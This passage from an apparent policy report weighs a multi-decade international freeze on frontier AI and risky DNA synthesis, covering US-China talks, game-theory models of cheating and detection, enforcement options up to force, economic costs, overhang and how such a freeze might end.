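| Limits on human cloning | Cloned babies | Low in the laboratory | Very little | National governments | Nearly thirty years | Nobody credibly |
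| Limits on heritable gene editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Low in the laboratory | Potentially high | National governments | Decades in some countries | He Jiankui |
| Mirror life effort | Creation of mirror bacteria | Low, but few groups have the skills | Little for bacteria, more for mirror molecules | Scientists and funders | Since 2024 | Nobody known |

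## Would the United States and China agree, and what if someone cheated?

In November 2026, neither the United States nor China was close to accepting a freeze. President Trump rejects international limits on AI. China supports cooperation on safety but objects to controls that would hold back its technology. A freeze could still suit both countries if each feared losing the race or feared what the winner might build. It would then depend on catching cheaters before they gained an irreversible lead.

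### What the two governments say

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS. In September, in Washington, they formally set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which differ mainly in one term. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The American term is misleading because the talks are not about halting superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

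Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports.

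Trump and Xi met later that day and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent presented this as a major achievement of the trip and said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. He also argued that American laboratories have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If the US government sees its lead as a safety measure, it has little reason to give that lead up.

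China's public position sounds more favourable to an agreement. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites. But in July he had criticised "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American export controls. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's rise, according to an opinion column in Jewish World Review. China might therefore support a freeze that it helped to run, but reject the same freeze if it came from Washington.

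Specialists disagree about how much the talks could achieve. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, wants them to produce some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* replies that this would treat a discussion about reducing risk as an arms-control negotiation. McGuire himself thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged the two governments to use that summit to start gaining time to deal with the risks of advanced AI.

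Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

#### The proposal for nuclear-style controls

In September 2026, the security experts Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals that borrow from nuclear arms control. Both belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, agreeing on a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and setting up a military hotline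 for AI incidents (The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, although the agreement in Shenzhen partly resembles them. The proposals concern the military use of AI and would not limit chips, training or research. They could still make a later freeze safer by helping the two governments handle accidents and false alarms. There is reason to doubt this, because Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing military hotline when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

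### What the companies say

The heads of the leading American AI companies have described the danger in terms close to MIRI's. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Yet no leading AI company appears to have endorsed a hardware freeze lasting decades. These companies have supported much narrower measures, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders and, in Anthropic's case, giving outside evaluators access to its work.

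Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because each company might prefer that everyone stopped but would only lose its place by stopping alone. If that is the real reason companies continue, they should accept a binding rule for everyone more readily than a voluntary pause. But the explanation is also convenient for a company that wants to continue, and nobody can test it until a government offers such a rule.

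Chipmakers would have more to lose than AI developers, who could keep selling access to their existing models. So governments should expect stronger opposition to a halt in chip production than to a cap on training.

### Who gains from stopping now

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had catalogued, and China about 15 per cent. The catalogue covered only part of the world's stock, but few experts doubt that the American lead is large. If a freeze stopped all chip production now, the ratio of about five to one would stay roughly the same for as long as both countries' chips lasted.

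A freeze that preserved the American lead could appeal to a US government that expected China to catch up, but one that expected to pull further ahead would have to give up the extra lead. China might accept a permanent five-to-one disadvantage if it expected the gap to grow to fifty to one, but those terms would look terrible if it expected to close the gap.

A production halt is therefore easiest to negotiate when both governments are pessimistic about the race. Both now seem fairly optimistic. McGuire says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

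The ratio would also affect breakout time. If the agreement collapsed, a training run that took the United States two months would take China about ten, assuming equally good methods. China could reasonably ask the United States to retire some chips first, or ask to keep building until the gap was smaller. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller quota of battleships than the United States and Britain, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

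A cap on training, by contrast, would hold every country to the same limit however many chips it owned. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". China would still have fewer chips for running models, but the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train better models. The United States would therefore have more reason to prefer a production halt, and China to prefer a training cap. A deal might combine the two, with the United States accepting equal limits on training and China accepting a smaller stock of chips.

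This bargaining matters less if both governments believe MIRI's central claim, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. The United States and China would still argue over the terms, but neither would gain from building it first, so neither would have a reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and nothing Trump said in Shenzhen suggests that he shares MIRI's view.

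### When cheating would pay

A simple game-theory model shows how much a freeze depends on quick detection. Suppose two governments can each keep the freeze or secretly break it. Each year, a government receives *R* points if both keep the freeze, *T* if it cheats without the other knowing, and *P* if both race openly. Inspectors discover cheating after *L* years, after which both governments race openly forever. Governments value each year δ times as much as the year before, where δ is less than 1.

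Keeping the freeze forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* for *L* years and *P* from then on, which is worth [*T*(1 − δᴸ) + *P*δᴸ]/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

δᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The following numbers are invented for illustration. With *R* = 3, *T* = 5, *P* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, so restraint is the better choice if inspectors discover cheating within about 6.6 years. If secret cheating is worth 20 points a year instead of 5, they must discover it within about one year.

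The last column of the table adds a 10 per cent chance each year that politics will end the freeze anyway. This lowers the effective δ from 0.9 to 0.81 and halves the time available, because a government has less to lose by breaking an agreement that may soon collapse.

| Yearly value of secret cheating (*T*) | Detection needed within | With a 10% yearly chance of political collapse |
|---|---|---|
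| 5 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 20 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 50 | 5 months | 10 weeks |

Fithian estimates that OpenAI probably took four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If cheating is worth 20 points a year, the formula implies that inspectors could take 13 months to catch a project and still deter it. A project could finish two such training runs in that time, which is a reason to be suspicious of the formula.

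Fear of the race has the opposite effect. If leaders thought an open race was likely to end in disaster, and so valued it at −10 points, inspectors would have 5.4 years even with *T* at 20. If they thought that secretly building advanced AI was just as dangerous, *T* would fall below *R* and they would not want to cheat. Convincing leaders of the danger could therefore help a freeze as much as better sensors would.

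The model also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that a false alarm would end the agreement, it would have only a 55 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, even if nobody cheated. Governments could reduce this risk by investigating before they retaliate, but the delay would give a real cheat more time.

### A lead that nobody could reverse

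In the model, the threat of a renewed race deters cheating because a country that cheats would have to live with that race for years. A decisive AI lead would remove the threat. If a secret project produced systems that could disable the other country's weapons, or make the cheating country's economy grow many times faster, the other country would discover the cheating too late to undo those gains. A country would then gain more by cheating than by complying, however much it valued the future.

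Even a small chance of such a lead can change the result. In the first example, with *T* = 5, if inspectors discover cheating after one year, the government that cheated averages 1.4 points a year after discounting, compared with 3 for restraint. If the project might also win a permanent lead worth an average of 100 points a year, cheating becomes the better choice once the chance of that lead exceeds about 1.6 per cent.

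Inspectors therefore have to find a project before it can succeed, however large the later punishment would be. This is why breakout time matters so much in a freeze. If inspectors take a year to find a dangerous training run, other governments still have time to act when the run would take ten years with the chips available, but not when it would take three months.

A government that suspects its rival is close to a decisive lead has a reason to restart its own project first, even without proof. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns of this in an essay on countries outside the agreement. Other states would probably try to sabotage a project that was racing to finish. But if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

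Nobody knows whether AI can give one country a lead of this kind. Rivals might copy the new systems within months, or factories and armies might take years to use them. The more gradual the advantage, the better the simple model fits and the more a threat of later punishment deters cheating.

### Countries that stay out

A freeze by one or two countries alone would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

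MIRI argues that the United States, China and their close allies could prevent forbidden projects in countries that stay out of an agreement, without persuading every government to join. Together they control the main chokepoints in chipmaking. They could refuse to sell outsiders chips or the equipment to make them, and could check that nobody was renting computing power from abroad for such a project.

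Members would also reward countries that joined. These countries could use the coalition's data centres for permitted work, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay less of the cost of monitoring. A country that refused could lose access to markets for its AI services. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so these offers and threats would influence their decisions.

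Researchers can move abroad more easily than factories can, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that a few leading ones could greatly strengthen a foreign project. It also worries that member states might secretly send forbidden work to countries without inspectors. The agreement's research ban would therefore apply to citizens and companies of member states anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make it more expensive for an outside government to hire them.

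This is a strong argument about countries that have few chips and cannot make their own, but it fails if China stays out, since Chinese companies already ship more than a million AI chips a year. MIRI accepts that any country with a very large number of advanced chips must be in the coalition.

A freeze of several decades might also give a country outside the coalition enough time to catch up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that better training methods in such a country could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years.

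MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with governments that pursue forbidden technology. But severe sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and repeated sabotage did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

### From sanctions to force

Under MIRI's agreement, members would first share intelligence and whistleblower reports, then ask to inspect the suspected site within 24 hours. If a government refused or the inspectors found a forbidden project, members could impose sanctions, trade restrictions and visa bans. The next step would be "cyber interdiction", or breaking into the project's computers to disrupt it. After that, members could seize or disable the chips, and in extreme cases destroy them. They would have to limit harm to others. The same steps would apply to members, former members and countries that had never joined.

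The likely effects depend greatly on the target.

| Step | A small state that cannot make AI chips | The United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspection | The coalition can make trade depend on access | The target can veto the inspection |
| Sanctions | Could do great damage, but may take years to change policy | Would also hurt the country that imposed them |
| Cyber operation | Could delay the project, if the attackers can get in | Could look like the start of a war |
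| Seizing or destroying chips | Could start a regional war | Could lead to nuclear war |

Sanctions could be too slow even against a small state. They often take years to change a government's policy, if they change it at all, while a site with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run above MIRI's limit in little more than a day. The coalition might have to skip the milder steps whenever a project was close to success, and a government that knew this would have good reason to hide its project until the last moment.

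Sisson and Jiang's proposals suggest that cyber operations are not safer than missiles. The experts in their dialogue fear that an AI system that interfered with nuclear command networks could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A cyber operation against a data centre could cause similar confusion if it spread to other networks or cut off local electricity, because the country under attack would have to decide whether its rival was enforcing a treaty or preparing for war.

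A physical attack on a nuclear power such as the United States, China or Russia would be far more dangerous than the bombing of nuclear sites in Syria and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These powers' military and civilian AI may also share data centres, so an attack on a forbidden training run could destroy systems that the target considers essential to its defence.

MIRI justifies the threat of attack by arguing that a single unaligned superintelligence would be "more catastrophic than even nuclear war". If that is right, a government could rationally accept some risk of nuclear war to stop one. But the threat deters only if the other side believes the government would carry it out. A president who has called AI "almost completely good" could not credibly threaten to bomb a Chinese data centre. A leader convinced of the danger, on the other hand, might attack on weak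 evidence, and could easily mistake an ordinary data centre for a prohibited one.

Force is therefore most useful as a background threat against smaller countries while the United States and China agree. If one of those two breaks the freeze, the other's most realistic response is to resume its own development. That return to the race is the only punishment in the simple model, and it deters cheating only if the cheater does not already have a decisive lead. A freeze between nuclear powers needs long breakout times because neither can safely rely on force instead.

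### Promises that have to outlast leaders

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and his term ends in January 2029. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Friendly leaders can start an agreement quickly, but a thirty-year freeze would also need the support of people who are now at school.

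If a thirty-year freeze had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of seven presidential elections, it would have about a 48 per cent chance of surviving them all. With a 95 per cent chance each time, that would rise to about 70 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the risk might be highest in the first few elections, since voters could later come to see the freeze as normal. But they could also forget why it existed, because a successful freeze would prevent the events that might convince people they needed it.

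A formal treaty would help less than it might appear. Adopting one takes the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, but a president can leave one far more easily, as George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Ordinary laws requiring chip monitoring and export controls would add some protection, because a president cannot repeal them alone. But Congress could repeal them, and an unwilling president could enforce them weakly.

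China has no competitive national elections, and Xi has led it since 2012. That gives its policy more continuity than America's, but it also means that a few people could reverse the policy without public debate. Xi is 73, so a thirty-year agreement would almost certainly depend on at least one successor keeping it. Negotiators on each side would know little about the views of the other country's future leaders.

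Governments could make the freeze harder to reverse by dismantling chip factories. A new president can cancel a promise in a day but would need years to rebuild the factories. That delay would give the other country time to respond and would reduce the temptation to leave. It would also make the original decision much harder, because leaders would be giving up something their successors could not quickly recover. Both sides could dismantle their factories in stages, each waiting for proof that the other had finished one stage before starting the next. The United States and China would still need considerable trust to begin, and so far they have agreed on little more than talks, a warning channel and human involvement in military decisions.

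## What would a freeze cost, and how would it end?

A halt in AI chip production could cost trillions of dollars, though much of that would be lost future growth, which nobody can measure. The hardwired pause would cost less because companies could keep expanding their use of existing models. Banning advanced DNA synthesizers would cost far less than either. An AI freeze would end most dangerously if it collapsed suddenly, when training methods had improved a lot and most of the old chips still worked.

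### Investment and share prices

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* notes. If a production halt halved this spending, which would otherwise have stayed at its 2026 level, the four companies would invest about $3.6 trillion less over ten years. The loss to the economy would be smaller, because they or their shareholders would put some of the money to other uses.

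Advocates of a production halt say that AI investment provided 20 to 40 per cent of American economic growth in 2025. That would be 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points in an economy growing by 2 per cent a year. They expect a halt to cause a severe market fall and probably a recession, and argue that waiting would make the damage worse, which gives them a reason to stress how dependent the economy has become. Their figure may also overstate the direct effect on American output, because national accounts subtract imports and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Taiwan and South Korea would bear part of the loss.

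Share prices have already fallen in response to a much milder proposal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most capable models, but not for a halt to training. On the next trading day Nvidia fell 3 per cent, Intel 6 per cent and SoftBank, a major OpenAI shareholder, 11 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown* reports that South Korea's main share index fell 3.6 per cent.

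A private investor has modelled a two-year pause starting in 2028. In his central case, America's S&P 500 share index falls 28 per cent at once and is still down 18 per cent a year later. Chip companies initially lose 56 per cent and the leading AI developers 69 per cent. Under other assumptions, the index's initial fall ranges from 19 to 36 per cent. He assumes that investors would otherwise expect economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2040, so much of the loss consists of profits that might never have come. Share prices reflect expected profits, so adding their fall to the lost output would be double counting.

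Companies have also promised to pay for computing they do not yet have. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years. If a halt prevented suppliers from delivering the chips, governments would have to decide whether to compensate anyone, and lenders could lose money even on data centres already built.

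### A full halt or a hardwired pause

The difference in cost depends mainly on how much people want to use existing models. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will use 120 quadrillion tokens a month by 2030, 24 times the level at the time of the forecast. After a production halt, companies could move their training chips to inference, but that would fall far short of a 24-fold increase unless models also needed much less compute per token. Prices would rise, and low-value uses would disappear first.

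Under the hardwired pause, factories could meet that demand with inference-only chips. At the speed Taalas claims, about 2.7 million HC1s running continuously could produce 120 quadrillion tokens a month. The chip industry could feasibly make that many, but the HC1 runs a tiny model, and each copy of a leading model would need many chips. The early years would probably be the most expensive, because factories would stop making training chips before they could supply enough replacements.

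Fithian and Holliday told Nautilus that their pause would not crash the American economy. They are advocates too, but some market analysts also expect a pause in training to do limited damage. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that it would not materially slow the growth of AI companies, because they could keep selling their current models. He was not discussing a halt in chip production.

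The cheaper pause is also less secure. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that users can get much better results from a finished model by having it attempt a problem many times, combining several models' answers, or giving it tools and letting it work in stages. All of these take more inference, which the hardwired pause is designed to make plentiful. Governments could also limit the supply of inference chips, but they would lose part of the economic benefit.

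A freeze would force weather forecasters and scientists who use AI accelerators to keep old hardware running. It might benefit makers of electric cars and household devices, which compete with the AI industry for manufacturing capacity and face rising chip prices that Fortune attributes to excessive demand.

### Lives lost to delay

Better AI might speed up the discovery of cures, as IFP points out in arguing that governments should not slow development lightly. Nobody knows how many lives faster discovery would save. Doctors could still use existing models during a freeze, and MIRI's agreement would allow new ones built for particular medical tasks. Clinical trials also take years, so delays to cures would cause few deaths in the first years of a freeze, though the number could be much higher later.

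To illustrate the disagreement with a rough calculation, suppose a freeze lasts thirty years and 8 billion people are alive. The last column shows how far the freeze would have to reduce the chance of human extinction to save as many of those people as would die because of it.

| Lives lost each year through slower medicine | Total over thirty years | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
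| 100,000 | 3 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 1 million | 30 million | 0.4 points |
| 10 million | 300 million | 3.8 points |
| 30 million | 900 million | 11 points |

Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If a freeze halved that chance, it would by this measure be worth up to 13 million lives a year, more than a fifth of the world's current annual deaths. A reader who put the risk at 0.1 per cent, and also assumed a freeze would halve it, would reject the freeze if it led to more than about 130,000 deaths a year.

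The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for a freeze if it prevented extinction. It also counts the death of a ninety-year-old the same as a child's. Most importantly, it assumes that the freeze works. A freeze that collapsed after fifteen years could lead to millions of deaths by delaying medicine, and then to the same race it was meant to prevent.

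### What biology would lose

How much harm a biological freeze would do depends on which machines it covers. If governments banned only benchtop synthesizers that make gene-length DNA, researchers could still order that DNA from a company. They would wait longer for it, and the delay would hurt laboratories far from the big suppliers most. Forecasters expected fewer than a hundred such machines to be in use by 2030, so the immediate harm would be small. But the ban might also prevent later uses of fast local synthesis that nobody has thought of yet.

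Banning every new synthesizer would be far more harmful, because DNA companies need them too and could not replace worn-out machines or adopt better ones. If governments had frozen the technology in 2002, a research budget that now buys the DNA for 300 viral genomes might still buy only one. Diagnostic companies would struggle to get short strands for their tests, and developers of gene therapies would be stuck with today's error rates.

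A freeze that caused a shortage of synthetic DNA could delay vaccines during a pandemic. Scientists can begin designing an mRNA vaccine from a virus's published sequence, but they need to order DNA to make it. Governments might avoid a delay by giving vaccine developers priority. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, an average of nearly 40,000 a day, so even a week's delay in a similar pandemic could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths.

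Screening is a much cheaper precaution than a freeze. Based on costs in a study that IFP cites, a million customer checks would cost about $14 million with human reviewers, or $1.2 million with help from AI. Companies would also have to pay staff to review suspicious sequences, and some harmless orders would arrive late. Still, screening would add little to the cost of most research.

A freeze should therefore be judged by what it adds to good screening. If it caused 10,000 deaths a year by slowing medicine, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of a pandemic that killed 20 million people by a further 1 in 2,000 to save as many lives as it took. Nobody can say with confidence whether it would. IFP knows of no biological weapon made with synthetic DNA, so there is no record to estimate the danger from, and the number of deaths from slower research is just as uncertain.

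### Who would gain power

Critics of MIRI's plan fear that it would help governments control their citizens. Officials would know who owned large groups of chips, what people trained on them and which researchers had the skills to break the rules. A government could use this information to deny computing power to its opponents. Some critics also warn that any institution strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might become a permanent global tyranny.

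Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their proposed agreement. They suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and public reporting as safeguards, and note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and conducts extensive surveillance. They think the present race is more dangerous because a private company would probably build superintelligence and, if it were aligned, the few people who controlled it might gain unrivalled military and economic power.

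IFP, which does not advocate a freeze, shares some of this concern. It warns that a company might automate its own research and keep far more capable models for itself than it sells to the public, though it considers this speculative. It also wants governments to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, so its position gives some support to both sides.

MIRI's reply depends on developers being able to align a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts they can do soon. If they cannot, nobody would control the system, so its builders would not become dictators. The reply should therefore be most persuasive to people who are optimistic about alignment but distrust AI companies. Someone who distrusts governments more than AI companies could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion, particularly in a country where courts and newspapers cannot expose abuse.

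#### Protected monopolists

Companies could also gain from a freeze. In Mint, the proposers of the hardwired pause warn that developers of the approved models could exploit their market power unless governments regulate them. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports similar criticism of the milder slowdown that AI executives proposed in September 2026, when many smaller firms were trying to catch up. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that if Anthropic and OpenAI could shape regulation, "they can prevent competition".

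ChinaTalk expects a slowdown in the United States to hurt American laboratories, but not all the lost revenue to go to Chinese ones. Openly published models would provide some competition, since any company with enough chips could offer them to customers. But a hardwired chip runs only the model built into it, so governments that approved just one or two models would be choosing which developers succeed.

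A full production halt would benefit the owners of existing chips. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and they could charge more for it as demand grew. Nvidia would lose most of its business while some of its customers made large profits. Those customers might lobby to keep the freeze after it was no longer needed for safety.

Governments could cap prices or tax the extra profits. Under Plan A, companies can trade a fixed supply of computing permits. The proceeds fund a dividend to citizens, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the scenario. A similar scheme could share the gains from scarcity during a freeze, but it would also make the treasury dependent on them.

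### Would AI jump ahead when the freeze ended?

Some opponents of a pause think it could make AI more dangerous by creating an overhang, a gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build. If chips and training methods improve during the pause, developers can close that gap quickly once it ends, leaving safety researchers little time to study each new system and society little time to adapt.

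Halting chip production removes the part of the overhang that comes from new hardware. But researchers could still find better methods, and those improvements would all become usable at once.

Advocates reply that governments could release hardware in steps. If training methods became 1,000 times as efficient by the end of the freeze, developers could match Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of what xAI used. Governments could start with that limit and triple it each year, so that it reached Grok 4's original scale in a little over six years. Inspectors could stop the increases if a new model behaved dangerously.

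This is a good answer if the agreement survives until the last step, but nobody controls the release if it collapses. The table illustrates a collapse after ten years. It multiplies the share of today's training chips still available by the improvement in methods, so 1 means today's position. The threefold improvement is roughly what a fairly successful research ban might allow.

| What happened to training chips | Methods 1,000 times better | Methods 3 times better |
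|---|---|---|
| Production continued and the stock grew tenfold | 10,000 | 30 |
| Production stopped and 9 per cent failed each year | 390 | 1.2 |
| Governments retired all but 1 per cent | 10 | 0.03 |

Stopping production helps, but in the middle row developers could still use 390 times as much effective computing as they have today. Retiring the old chips gives far better protection against a sudden collapse of the freeze. That protection would be temporary, because factories that made inference-only chips during the freeze could switch back to training chips. A successful research ban would protect against a jump in every case, but governments would find it the hardest part of a freeze to enforce.

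#### Other technologies

The best evidence against a jump is *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external stopped progress and faster growth followed. It found only one reasonable match, the land speed record.

Nobody broke the land speed record between 1939 and 1947, and it did not improve much until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once a driver put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years. It then stalled again without quite returning to its earlier trend. Alcohol Prohibition in the United States is a different sort of test because the ban ended completely in 1933. Production costs for those years are not available, but Americans drank less after Prohibition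 than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people move to other fields while it lasts, and suppliers have less reason to improve parts they can no longer sell. All three could apply to AI. A reader replied that AI might be different because its progress may depend mainly on computing, which would get cheaper during a pause. That objection is much weaker against a freeze that stops chip production.

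The search makes a jump after an orderly end to the freeze seem less likely than many people assume. It is weaker evidence about what would follow a collapse, because none of the examples involved two great powers that feared each other and had kept thousands of working machines in storage. Investors might hesitate to return to AI after a long ban, but a government that thought its rival was racing would not wait for them.

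### Who decides when to stop

Proposals differ on whether a freeze should end on a date or when the world meets certain conditions.

| Proposal | When it would end | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | After years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse | The executive council, at first the United States and China |
| Hardwired pause | After about ten years, depending on how efficient training becomes | The governments taking part |
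| Plan A | In 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved | The United States and China |
| Production halt | In steps, once governments consider it safe | The countries that control chip production |
| US-only pause | When rules for safe training are ready | The American government |

Scher and colleagues add that governments might first want a single, internationally monitored project to take over development, as well as plans for unemployment and the concentration of power. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 that also asked for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence. The more of these conditions governments adopt, the longer the freeze may last. Unemployment and the concentration of power have been political problems for centuries, and nobody could say exactly when a country had solved them.

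Alignment methods are also hard to test without building the systems they are meant for. Researchers could spend twenty years making small models safe and still be unsure whether their methods would work on a superintelligence. The "scientific preserves" in the hardwired pause, where scientists could train models under supervision, would provide better evidence but carry some of the risk that the freeze is meant to avoid. Kokotajlo does not expect the alignment problem to be solved in time under present conditions, according to Rodriguez and Cox, so even Plan A's pause might last well beyond 2040.

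Under MIRI's voting rules, either the United States or China could veto lifting the restrictions, even if nearly every expert thought doing so was safe. Either country could also end the freeze in practice by leaving the agreement.

A freeze could become permanent without anyone choosing that. AI Impacts points out that the people who won a temporary ban are usually still there to defend it when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. The rules on recombinant DNA, for example, are still tighter than they were before the 1974 pause. With AI, the overhang would add to this effect, because each year of better methods would make lifting the freeze look more dangerous, and cautious governments might keep extending it. If AI could by then be made safe, people would go without its benefits for no good reason.

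The freeze could just as easily end too early. Its costs would be most visible in the first few years, when share prices had fallen and former AI workers were looking for jobs, and a new government might abandon it to revive the economy. Leaders might also decide to build superintelligence first because a rival's secret project seemed close to success. Scher and colleagues expect some leaders to face this choice. If Gan's model is right, voluntary cooperation could also break down long before alignment researchers finished their work.

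An expiry date would guard against a permanent freeze, but a deadlocked legislature could then end the freeze by failing to renew it. Without an expiry date, the same deadlock would keep the freeze in place. Governments could reduce the danger in both cases by retiring most training chips early, so that even if the freeze ended by accident, they would have some time to negotiate before anyone could train a much more capable model.
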